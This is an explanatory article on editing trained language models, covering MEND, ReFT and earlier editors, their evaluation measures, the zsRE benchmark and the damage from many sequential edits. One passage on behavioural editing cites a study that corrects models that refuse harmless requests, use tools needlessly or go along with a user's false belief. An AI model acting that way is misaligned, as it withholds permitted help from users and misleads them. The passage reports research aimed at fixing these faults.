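# Gradient-based and representation-based editing of language models, and what they show about pretraining

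## What it means to edit a language model

Model editing means changing a trained language model's output on a chosen set of inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, a long training run on a very large body of text, and that knowledge is not updated as facts change. Repeating pretraining for every correction would cost too much, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for cheaper ways to correct models.

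A widely used example comes from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editing method MEND. A model from 2019 answers "Theresa May" when a user asks who the prime minister of the UK is. After the edit, it should answer "Boris Johnson" however the user words the question, and its answer about Lionel Messi's football team should stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues made this edit on T5-small, a small question-answering model. They supplied only the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with its new answer, and the model's answer to "Who is the UK PM?" changed as well. The new answer is now out of date too, because Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, according to Scripps News' *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister* (2026). The example still holds, since changing a model's answer counts as an edit whether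 or not the new answer is true.

### What happens inside the model

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then updates these vectors in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden representation. In the smaller models used in early editing papers, it is a list of 768 numbers.

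Each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "minister" can include information from the vector for "UK". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. Researchers often describe MLP layers as a store of facts, which is why many editing methods target them. Both parts use weights, the matrices of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same across prompts, but the model computes new hidden representations for each one.

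To make a prediction, the model multiplies a final hidden representation by a matrix W, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An autoregressive model such as GPT predicts the next token from the tokens before it:

p(next token | x₁, …, xₙ) = softmax(W hₙ)

Here hₙ is the final hidden representation of the last token. A masked model such as BERT hides a token and predicts it from the text on both sides:

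p(xᵢ | all the other tokens) = softmax(W hᵢ)

GPT can generate "Boris Johnson" token by token. BERT fills in a missing token or, with a small classifier on top, classifies a claim as true or false. T5 and BART, which also appear often in editing experiments, use one stack of layers to process the question and another to generate the answer.

Training requires a measure of error, the loss. Editing papers commonly use −log p(a | x), where x is the prompt and a is the desired answer. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is gradient descent on a pretrained model with new examples.

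### The definition of an edit and its three measures

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the task a formal shape that later work has largely kept. Write f for the original model and f′ for the edited one. An edit is then a set of four things: an input x, a desired output a, a set P of paraphrases of x, and a set U of unrelated inputs. At the moment of editing, the method receives only x and a. The paraphrases and unrelated inputs serve to test the result, and some methods also use such sets beforehand to train the editor. With #{…} for "the number of" and |P| for the size of P, the measures are:

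- Edit success = #{q in P or equal to x, with f′(q) = a} / (|P| + 1)
- Generality = #{q in P with f′(q) = a} / |P|
- Locality = #{u in U with f′(u) = f(u)} / |U|

This definition of edit success includes paraphrases of the edit prompt, as Mitchell and colleagues' does. Many papers score only the edit prompt and call the result reliability or efficacy, so two figures for "success" may measure different things. A toy set of ten prompts, with invented outputs, illustrates the arithmetic.

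| Role | Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| P | Who is the UK PM? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| P | Who heads the British government? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| P | Which politician is Britain's prime minister? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| P | Who is premier of the United Kingdom? | Theresa May | Theresa May |
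| U | What team does Messi play for? | Barcelona | Barcelona |
| U | What is the capital of Namibia? | Windhoek | Windhoek |
| U | Who is the prime minister of India? | Narendra Modi | Narendra Modi |
| U | Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Boris Johnson |
| U | What artist recorded Thriller? | Madonna | Madonna |

The edited model gives the new answer on four of the five prompts about Britain, so edit success is 4/5, or 0.8. It would be 1 if measured on the edit prompt alone. Generality is 3/4, or 0.75, because one paraphrase still yields the old answer. Locality is 4/5, or 0.8, because only the answer about France changed. The wrong answer about Thriller counts towards locality because locality measures whether answers stay the same, regardless of whether they are correct.

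Other measures of damage give different numbers for the same edit. Mitchell and colleagues report drawdown, the fall in accuracy on other data. By 2019 standards, the toy model got four of its five unrelated answers right before the edit and three afterwards, a drawdown of 0.2. De Cao and colleagues divide this fall by the starting accuracy, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A finer measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the original and edited models. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and positive when they differ, even if the top answer stays the same.

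Errors like the France one in the table also occur in real models. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a larger T5 model to say that Opel makes the Astra, it also began to name Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. The opposite failure occurred too. After an edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model still gave the old wrong answer to the more clumsily worded question "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

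Generality in this sense covers rewordings of the edited fact but not facts it implies, such as who the British prime minister's spouse is after an edit changes the prime minister. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, show why such cases are hard. An edit example specifies the desired output for one string of text, and indefinitely many models fit that string equally well while disagreeing about everything else. They also found that recent models, deployed as ordinary chatbots, often reach the implied answer after a classic edit, apparently by reasoning from the new fact. The earlier conclusion that edits hardly ever carry over to implied facts may therefore owe a good deal to tests that require the answer immediately after the prompt.

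### The zsRE benchmark

Many of the figures in this field come from the zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) dataset. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train programs to extract facts from Wikipedia sentences, not to test model editing. They paid crowd workers to write question templates for each type of fact, such as "What is x's alma mater?" for a person's education. This cost roughly $1,250 and yielded 1,192 templates after checking, about ten for each of 120 relations. Filling in the names produced more than 30 million examples, each with a question and a sentence to search for the answer.

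De Cao and colleagues turned this into an editing test by removing the sentence, so the model has to answer from its weights. They liked zsRE for its human-written paraphrases, but only 30 per cent of their data had any, so they generated more by translating questions into German and back. They then discarded every paraphrase on which the unedited model's answer differed from its answer to the original question. This filter matters when interpreting generality scores, because it removes the wordings on which the model was already inconsistent. For the new answers, they used the model's next most likely answers, which tend to be plausible and false. One edit in this style changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa.

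Evaluations often score answers token by token, so a test case scores 0.75 if three of the target answer's four tokens are the model's top predictions (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*). *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match, a stricter rule, but still reports efficacy, generalisation and locality on zsRE. It also uses CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. According to Pohl and colleagues, CounterFact was created because unedited models often already gave high scores to zsRE's target answers.

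### Why plain fine-tuning looked inadequate

The obvious way to make the model answer "Boris Johnson" is to fine-tune it on that one question until it gets the answer right. But the loss covers only that prompt, so the change may work only for that exact wording. Because every prompt runs through the same weights, the change can also disturb answers that have nothing to do with Britain.

De Cao and colleagues measured both problems. They fine-tuned a BERT fact-checking model on one claim at a time, stopping when the verdict flipped or after 100 steps. Updating only the first layer flipped the verdict on every edited claim but on just 42 per cent of the paraphrases, and it preserved 99 per cent of other verdicts. Updating all layers raised the paraphrase figure to 96 per cent but preserved only 87 per cent of other verdicts. On zsRE questions with a BART model, updating all layers worked on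 every edit and on about 98 per cent of generated paraphrases, but only 68 per cent of other answers stayed the same. Keeping the weights close to their old values is not enough to preserve other answers, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the outputs. When De Cao and colleagues trained their own editor with only a constraint of this kind, it preserved fewer than half of the other answers.

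The gap between fine-tuning and MEND varied with the model and task, though. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, which count paraphrases, fine-tuning reached an edit success of 0.58 against MEND's 0.88 on a T5 model with 2.8 billion parameters. On the 11-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning scored 0.87 and MEND 0.89, with almost no drawdown for either method. Fine-tuning did worse on text generation, scoring 0.29 against MEND's 0.86 on the small model distilGPT-2.

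*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) further weakens the case against fine-tuning. It points out that editing studies usually trained on each fact until the model had memorised it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training, worked better. With 1,000 zsRE edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, success on the edit prompts rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent, and success on paraphrases from 67 to 92. Updating on small batches of facts also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities. This makes fine-tuning viable for collections of edits, but it helps less with a single correction, for which the two routines are the same.

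### Two ways to make the change

Gradient-based editing changes the weights. MEND, the main example here, starts from the same gradient that fine-tuning would use, but passes it through a small editor network that Mitchell and colleagues train in advance on many sample edits. The editor network turns the gradient for "Boris Johnson" into a weight change designed to carry over to paraphrases and leave other answers unchanged. Adding this change to the weights completes the edit, and the model then runs the same way as before with slightly different weights.

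Representation-based editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. *ReFT* (representation finetuning, 2024) introduced the main example, a small learned function called an intervention that changes the hidden representations at chosen token positions in a chosen layer. As the model processes the question about the prime minister, the intervention overwrites some of its vectors, and the later layers use the altered vectors. Removing the intervention restores the original answer, "Theresa May". The method was designed for broader changes than editing single facts, and the paper tested it on commonsense and arithmetic reasoning, language understanding and instruction-following.

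The names are slightly misleading, because both methods depend on gradients. ReFT's intervention and MEND's editor network both learn their parameters by gradient descent on a loss. "Gradient-based" refers to what the editor takes as input after it has been trained. MEND's editor takes a gradient and outputs a change to the weights, while a trained ReFT intervention takes a hidden representation and outputs another one, without using a gradient. By this definition, plain fine-tuning is the simplest kind of gradient-based editing.

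### Facts and behaviour

A factual edit changes a fact in the model, such as who is prime minister, while a behavioural edit changes how the model responds across a class of prompts, such as its sentiment towards a topic, its readiness to refuse, or how it follows instructions. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating knowledge editing as a fine-grained operation, mostly on the feed-forward layers, and behavioural editing as a broader one. In an early example of behavioural editing, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), one edit made a small chatbot more negative about bananas and another made it more positive about vaccines.

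The three measures have to be adapted for edits to behaviour. No single string counts as the right output, and the edit has to work on an open-ended range of requests instead of paraphrases of one prompt. The prompts on which nothing should change now include some that closely resemble those on which the behaviour should change. *HeadEdit* (2026) tests edits against three faults: refusing harmless requests, using tools unnecessarily, and going along with a user's false belief. An edit that stops the model refusing harmless requests is no use if the model also starts to answer dangerous ones, so the evaluation tracks harmless and unsafe prompts separately. It also includes mathematics and science questions to check unrelated abilities. The distinction between editing facts and editing behaviour is less clear for the third fault, because the visible error is a wrong fact but the cause is a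 habit of deferring to the user.

Most research has focused on editing facts, and there are signs that behaviour is harder to edit. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used model editing to try to make a model judge things as a particular expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements differed greatly from the model's own. Subjective judgement may be unusually difficult to edit, so the result is limited evidence about refusal or tone.

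Pretraining could matter to both kinds of edit. A single correction does not determine how the model will respond to every other prompt, and according to Ye and colleagues, those responses depend partly on the model's properties before the edit. Pretraining produces most of those properties, including how widely a fact or habit is spread across the model's weights and what an intervention can use in its hidden representations.

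## How MEND turns a gradient into a weight change

The main obstacle for MEND's editor network is the size of the gradient it has to transform. A d × d weight matrix has a gradient with d² entries. In some 2021 models, d was already about 10,000, so an editor would have had to take in 100 million numbers to change a single matrix.

Mitchell and colleagues calculated how many parameters the simplest editor would need. Suppose the editor is purely linear and outputs a rank-1 weight change, which acts in a single direction and takes only 2d numbers to describe. Mapping the d² entries of the gradient to those 2d numbers still takes d² × 2d = 2d³ parameters. For d = 10,000 that is two trillion, about 180 times the size of the largest model in their experiments. Forcing the input through a bottleneck of r numbers reduces the count to r(d² + 2d), which is still more than 100 million parameters for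 each unit of r. MEND avoids this problem because a gradient can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries.

### Why the gradient is an outer product

For a single token, a weight matrix W in an MLP layer maps an input vector u to an output vector y = Wu, before any non-linear function is applied. Each component of the output is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ.

For this token, W affects the loss L only through y. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, so that δᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients from the last layer back to the first, produces δ along the way. The weight Wᵢⱼ appears in yᵢ and in no other component of y, so the chain rule leaves a single term:

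∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ)(∂yᵢ/∂Wᵢⱼ) = δᵢuⱼ

Collecting all the entries gives the whole gradient:

∇L = δuᵀ

This is an outer product. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in δ times the j-th number in u, so every row is a multiple of u and every column is a multiple of δ. Two vectors of length d therefore determine the matrix. An editor that takes u and δ as input processes 2d numbers instead of d² (20,000 instead of 100 million for d = 10,000) without losing information. If the matrix is not square, the count is the input length plus the output length.

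Each token in a prompt passes through the same matrix, so the gradient for the whole prompt is the sum of the tokens' outer products, Σₜ δₜuₜᵀ. Its rank can be as high as the number of tokens. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the final weight change has a rank of around 10, or 100 for some problems.

### One edit, step by step

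To change the answer about the British prime minister, MEND goes through five steps.

1. The model processes the question together with the new answer, "Boris Johnson". For each matrix that MEND will edit, the program stores the input vector u at every token.
2. The program computes the loss, −log p(a | x), and runs a backward pass. This yields a vector δ for each of those matrices at every token.
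3. The editor network takes u and δ, joined end to end, and outputs a vector of the same length. The program splits this output into a pseudo-activation ũ and a pseudo-delta δ̃.
4. Multiplying the two gives the outer product δ̃ũᵀ. The sum of these products over all tokens replaces the raw gradient.
5. The program subtracts this sum from the old weights, scaled by a step size α: W′ = W − α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ.

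MEND learns a single step size for each layer along with the editor. The procedure runs once per edit, whereas the fine-tuning baselines took up to 100 gradient steps. In GPT and BERT models, Mitchell and colleagues edited both MLP matrices in each of the last three blocks. In T5 and BART models, they edited both MLP matrices in each of the last two blocks of the encoder and decoder, eight matrices in all.

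### A worked example

A 2×2 matrix is enough to show what the editor can gain by changing the vectors. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the edit prompt gives u = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1), so the loss falls if the first output goes down and the second goes up. An unrelated prompt gives the input v = (2, 1), and the matrix's output for v should stay the same.

A raw gradient step changes the weights by −0.1 δuᵀ. For any input v, the output then shifts by

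−0.1 δ(u · v)

where u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Here u · v = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the output for the unrelated prompt shifts by (−0.2, 0.4). That is nearly as much as the shift for the edit prompt itself, (−0.25, 0.5).

Suppose the editor keeps δ but replaces u with the pseudo-activation ũ = (−1, 2). The dot product of ũ with v is −2 + 2 = 0, so the unrelated output does not change. Its dot product with u is −1 + 4 = 3, so the output for the edit prompt still shifts in the right direction. The table adds a paraphrase whose input vector is close to u.

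| Input to the matrix | Shift from the raw gradient | Shift with ũ = (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt, (1, 2) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.15, 0.3) |
| Paraphrase, (0.8, 2.1) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.17, 0.34) |
| Unrelated prompt, (2, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |

The edit prompt's output shifts less than before, but increasing the step size to α = 1/6 restores the full shift of (−0.25, 0.5), and the unrelated output still does not move. The vector ũ determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, while δ̃ determines the direction in which their outputs move.

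The example is easier than a real edit because it has only one unrelated prompt to protect. A single pseudo-activation leaves the output for an input unchanged only if the two vectors are perpendicular, and no vector can be perpendicular to every unrelated input while still changing the output for the edit prompt. Hidden representations also tend to point in similar directions. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between representations in models that answer questions about medical images, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors u and v in the example have a similarity of exactly 0.8. The paper measured representations of whole image–text pairs, not inputs to MLP matrices, so its figure is only a rough guide for MEND.

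### Inside the editor network

The editor network has two layers. Let z be the vector made by joining u and δ. The editor computes

h = z + σ(s₁ ⊙ (A₁B₁z + b) + o₁)

g(z) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ (A₂B₂h) + o₂)

and g(z) contains ũ and δ̃. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned bias, and the vectors s and o are learned scales and offsets. Each A is tall and narrow, each B short and wide, and their product has a low rank r. For 20,000 inputs the four matrices hold 80,000r parameters, or 8 million at an illustrative rank of 100. That is a long way below two trillion.

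Each layer is residual, meaning that it adds a correction to its input. At the start of training, MEND sets A₁ and A₂ to zero and fills B₁ and B₂ with random numbers, so both corrections are zero and the network returns its input unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues call this identity initialisation. MEND starts this way because the ordinary gradient is already a useful edit. The editor only has to learn how to change the gradient, whereas a randomly initialised editor would first have to learn to reproduce it.

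The vectors also need rescaling before they enter the network, because u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. MEND normalises each dimension of both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over the edit training set. The untrained editor returns these normalised vectors, so it does not reproduce the raw gradient step exactly. Subtracting the mean may also help with locality, because it removes the component that all inputs share, which is a large part of why a raw gradient step disturbs unrelated prompts. However, Mitchell and colleagues justify normalisation only by its effect on training and did not test this explanation.

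A separate editor for every matrix would multiply the number of parameters to train, so MEND shares A, B and b among all matrices of the same shape. Each MLP layer has one matrix that widens the token's vector and one that narrows it again, so two sets of shared parameters cover every MLP layer in the model. Each layer has its own scales and offsets, which let the editor adapt somewhat to that layer.

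### Training the editor

Each training example has three parts: an edit prompt with its new answer, a paraphrase of the prompt, and an unrelated input. The program applies the edit with the current editor, then tests the edited model on the other two parts. With p for the original model's probabilities, p′ for the edited model's, q for the paraphrase and x̄ for the unrelated input, the training loss is

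L = 0.1 × [−log p′(a | q)] + KL(p(· | x̄) ‖ p′(· | x̄))

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the paraphrase, which discourages edits that work only for the original wording. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any change in the output for the unrelated input. If the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 0.5 on the paraphrase, the first term contributes 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069. A divergence of 0.069 on the unrelated input would add the same amount to the loss.

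Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the editor and the step sizes but leaves the model's weights fixed. MEND therefore doesn't have to differentiate through the calculation of the original gradient, which saves a lot of memory. Training took less than a day on one GPU, even for a model with 11 billion parameters.

The method therefore needs many sample edits before it can make a real one. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues used the zsRE edits and machine-generated paraphrases from De Cao and colleagues. For GPT models, they built a set of about 68,000 Wikipedia passages, each paired with a ten-token continuation sampled from distilGPT-2. They made the "paraphrases" in this set by removing up to half of each passage from the beginning. Edit success on this task thus measures whether the edit still works with a shorter context, which is a narrower test than rewording a question.

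MEND draws its unrelated training inputs at random, so they rarely resemble the edit prompt, and the editor is trained little on telling similar prompts apart. Mitchell and colleagues blame this for edits that change outputs they shouldn't. For example, after they edited a model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice-president. They suggest training on unrelated inputs that are harder to distinguish from the edit prompt.

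*PropMEND* (2025) changes MEND's training examples so that an edit also changes the answers to questions about the consequences of the new fact. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on such questions rose from 8.3 without an edit to 76.7 when the facts resembled those in the editor's training data. When both the entities and the relations were unfamiliar, the score was only 18.3, compared with 31.7 when the new fact was placed in the prompt. An editor of this kind learns how to generalise from its sample edits, and this may not carry over to other kinds of fact.

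### Two forerunners

MEND drew on two earlier methods that also learned how to edit. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the editing method and trained the model itself to respond well to it. At each training step they made a trial edit of up to ten gradient steps, then minimised

L = L_base + c_edit L_edit + c_loc L_loc

L_base is the loss on the model's normal task, L_edit penalises a trial edit that fails, and L_loc is the divergence between the outputs before and after the edit. The constants c_edit and c_loc weight L_edit and L_loc. Because gradient descent steps are differentiable, training can adjust the starting weights so that a later edit does less harm.

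On a small image-classification task, the best ordinary editing procedure raised the error rate on test images by 1.77 percentage points per edit. After the special training, the same procedure raised it by 0.86 points, and the unedited model was as accurate as before. Weighting locality more heavily reduced the increase to 0.65 points, but raised the unedited model's error rate from 6.3 to 7.2 per cent. On German–English translation, the special training more than halved the loss of quality per edit, with no loss before the edit. On a much larger image dataset, it reduced the increase in error from 9.2 to 0.6 points when the edits were made in a newly added layer, although extra training without the editing terms was enough to reduce it to 2.8. When the edits were made in an existing layer, the increase barely changed, going from 3.9 to 3.8 points.

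This early case of training for editability shows that the same editing procedure can damage one model more than another, even when the two have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. Because editability was an explicit goal of the training, the result does not show that ordinary pretraining choices, made for other reasons, have effects of a similar size.

Sinitsin and colleagues also tried a version that left the weights unchanged. An extra network turned the correction into a vector, and the model added this vector to its activations for every later input. Damage was 1.06 points, close to the best result from changing weights. The method resembles later representation-based editing, although it used the same vector for every input.

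De Cao and colleagues left the model as it was and trained a separate editor, KnowledgeEditor. This editor reads the text of the edit: the question, the old answer and the new one. From that text it predicts a gate g between 0 and 1 and two matrices, M and B, and changes each weight matrix by

ΔW = g(M ⊙ ∇L + B)

M and B are each the outer product of two predicted vectors, which keeps the editor small. This means M can only rescale whole rows and columns of the gradient, and B can only add a rank-1 change. Training minimises the loss on the new answer while keeping the divergence on other inputs below a limit that tightens as the editor improves.

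On the small BERT fact-checking model, KnowledgeEditor changed 98.8 per cent of the verdicts it was meant to change and preserved 98.1 per cent of the others. It also changed 83 per cent of verdicts on paraphrases of the edited claims, or 95 per cent when its training included paraphrases. On this task, fine-tuning had not produced edits that both extended to paraphrases and left other verdicts unchanged.

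Like KnowledgeEditor, MEND uses a separate editor, but the editor's input is the gradient instead of the text. Mitchell and colleagues argue that KnowledgeEditor has to convert text into weight changes without information about which weights matter for the answer, and that its masks and offsets are too simple for edits with long answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either one separately. Their objections to the approach of Sinitsin and colleagues are more practical. Training for editability changes the model before anyone has asked for an edit, and it requires a second copy of the original model to check against. The approach used too much memory to run on their largest models.

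### Results in 2021

The main comparison used some of the largest openly available models of the time, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and T5-XXL (11 billion), which are small by present standards. Edit success in the table includes paraphrases, or shortened passages for GPT-J. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a smaller rise means less damage.

| Method | GPT-J: edit success | GPT-J: rise in perplexity | T5-XXL: edit success |
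|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.89 |

On GPT-J, MEND edited more reliably than fine-tuning and did about a quarter as much damage. KnowledgeEditor, which had worked on small models, failed almost completely on both GPT-J and T5-XXL. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that MEND is the only method that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. However, T5-XXL was the only model of that size they tested, and fine-tuning did almost as well on it. They suspect that edits did so little damage to T5-XXL because the model had not finished learning to answer questions, so any edit also gave it a little extra training.

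On distilGPT-2, a small model, the MEND paper's version of the method from Sinitsin and colleagues reached an edit success of 0.93, against 0.86 for MEND, and raised perplexity by less than half as much. The argument for MEND was that it worked across the whole range of model sizes and didn't change the model before an edit.

### Which parts of the design matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed MEND's components one at a time to measure what each contributes. On distilGPT-2, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without input normalisation and to 0.27 without identity initialisation. Removing either also made training take about ten times as long. Sharing parameters between layers did little harm, since separate editors reached the same 0.86 with slightly less damage. Transforming only δ and keeping the original u gave a success rate of 0.80, and transforming only u gave 0.63. Both versions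 also did roughly twice as much damage as the full method, so transforming the two vectors together mainly improves locality.

In the same tests on zsRE questions with the small BART model, the designs scored similarly. Success was still 0.97 without normalisation and 0.94 without identity initialisation. A simple lookup table did as well as MEND on this task. It stored the average hidden representation of each edited question and returned the new answer whenever a later question's representation was close enough. The table succeeded on more than 99 per cent of zsRE edits but only about 0.1 per cent of the Wikipedia continuations. High scores on zsRE are therefore weak evidence that an editor is good, at least for a small model and one edit at a time. On a harder version of zsRE, MEND scored 0.66 and the lookup table 0.32.

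When MEND edited attention matrices instead of MLP matrices, success fell from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. This agrees with the view that MLP layers store facts, but Mitchell and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that MLP layers contain most of a model's parameters, so editing them gives the editor more parameters to adjust. In earlier work by De Cao and colleagues, however, KnowledgeEditor could change any weight matrix in BART, and its largest changes were in the attention matrices that determine which tokens exchange information. Since the results for these two editors, which differ in design, point to different parts of the network, it is risky to infer where a fact is stored from where an edit succeeds.

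### Several edits at once

MEND can make a batch of edits by computing a weight change for each one and adding them together. For simplicity, suppose each prompt has a single token. After a batch, the output for prompt j shifts by

−α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢ(ũᵢ · uⱼ)

Only the term with i = j belongs to prompt j's own edit. Every other term is interference, so in a batch of 125 edits each prompt has 124 interference terms. Mitchell and colleagues trained and tested MEND for different batch sizes on zsRE, again with the small BART model.

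| Edits in the batch | MEND: edit success | Editable Neural Networks: edit success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The paper's text gives a success rate of 96 per cent for 25 edits, but the 0.89 in its table fits better with the neighbouring figures. Accuracy on other questions fell by only 0.012 with 125 edits, so interference mostly made the edits themselves fail. The comparison also shows that training a model so that a single edit succeeds easily does not guarantee that 25 will succeed together.

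### Later uses of the same design

Researchers still build on MEND's pair of transformed vectors. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the pair but adds a second network that selects which layers to change for each edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the shared matrices, with a separate scale and offset for each layer. It does not edit the third matrix that many recent models have in each MLP layer, which acts as a gate on the other two.

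*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary fine-tuning instead of single edits. Models trained on documents labelled as fictional often repeat the documents' claims as fact. Penman's editor works on LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank update to them. At every training step, the editor adds a correction to the update's gradient. Models trained this way identified the content as fictional about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for models trained on explicitly labelled documents.

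Penman's tests also support MEND's choices to keep a separate gradient vector for each token and to transform these vectors with a non-linear network. Training diverged when Penman's editor received averages over all tokens instead, and also when linear maps replaced its non-linear networks. Penman's editor has to guide a long series of updates, though, so the same changes might do less harm in a single edit.

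MEND has done poorly in some recent tests. Zhu and colleagues found that it corrected only 9 to 31 per cent of the targeted errors in four medical vision-language models, while fine-tuning with LoRA corrected 58 to 98 per cent. MEND's low scores reflect both harder editing conditions and stricter scoring. The researchers made the edits one after another, which the original editor was not trained to handle, and they required the models to write out each answer unaided. Many earlier evaluations made success easier by supplying the preceding words of the correct answer at each step.

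## Why many gradient-based edits in a row damage a model

A deployed model may need thousands of corrections over its lifetime, and each one applies to weights that earlier corrections have already changed. MEND works well for a single edit but fails when many edits are made in sequence. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested MEND by making 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in 400 successive batches of 20, then testing all of them. MEND scored zero on the edit prompts and their paraphrases. It also scored zero on unrelated questions, which suggests that the model itself had stopped working.

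### How the editor goes out of date

Mitchell and colleagues trained MEND's editor network on gradients from one model with fixed weights, W₀. Each edit in a sequence changes those weights, so the editor becomes less suited to the model.

1. For the first edit, the program computes the vectors u and δ with the weights W₀. The editor learned from vectors like these, so its weight change Δ₁ works.
2. The model now has the weights W₁ = W₀ + Δ₁. For the next edit, the program computes u and δ with W₁, and both differ slightly from what W₀ would have given.
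3. The editor still applies the transformation it learned for W₀. The resulting change, Δ₂, fits the current model a little less well and moves the weights further from W₀.
4. Each badly fitting change distorts the gradients for later edits, so the errors build up.

The means and variances that MEND uses to normalise its inputs also go out of date, because Mitchell and colleagues computed them over the edit training set. Suppose one entry of δ had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 during training. If earlier edits raise its typical size to 0.05, the editor receives inputs of around 5, whereas most of its training inputs were between −1 and 1.

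*Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) says that an editor network overfits to the model's present state, so it can make only a few updates before it needs retraining. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) says that MEND eventually loses all its ability to edit. Li and colleagues put the practical limit for editor networks at around 100 edits.

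An outdated editor can't be the whole explanation, because MEND still scored zero on zsRE with Llama-3-8B when Li and colleagues retrained its editor for each new edit. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, retraining raised success only from zero to 10 per cent. A retrained editor fits the current weights, but its training doesn't protect earlier edits, and it can't undo the damage they have already done.

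### Growth in the edited matrices

Part of that damage is visible as growth in the edited matrices, usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, including MEND. The norm of the edited matrices rose with every method, while the other matrices did not change. The models also got worse at general language tasks.

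A little algebra suggests why growth is the normal outcome. For a weight matrix W and an update Δ,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

where ⟨W, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the update has nothing to do with the existing weights, this middle term is close to zero and the norm goes up. It falls only if the update points against the existing weights strongly enough. How fast it grows depends on whether the updates resemble each other. Take a matrix with a norm of 100 and 2,000 updates with a norm of 2 each, all perpendicular to the original weights. If the updates are also perpendicular to one another, the final norm is √(100² + 2,000 × 2²), or about 134. If they all point the same way, it is about 4,000.

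Larger norms alone do not seem to harm a model. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that further pretraining and full fine-tuning also increased the norms, without hurting performance. They suggest that performance holds up because all the model's matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few.

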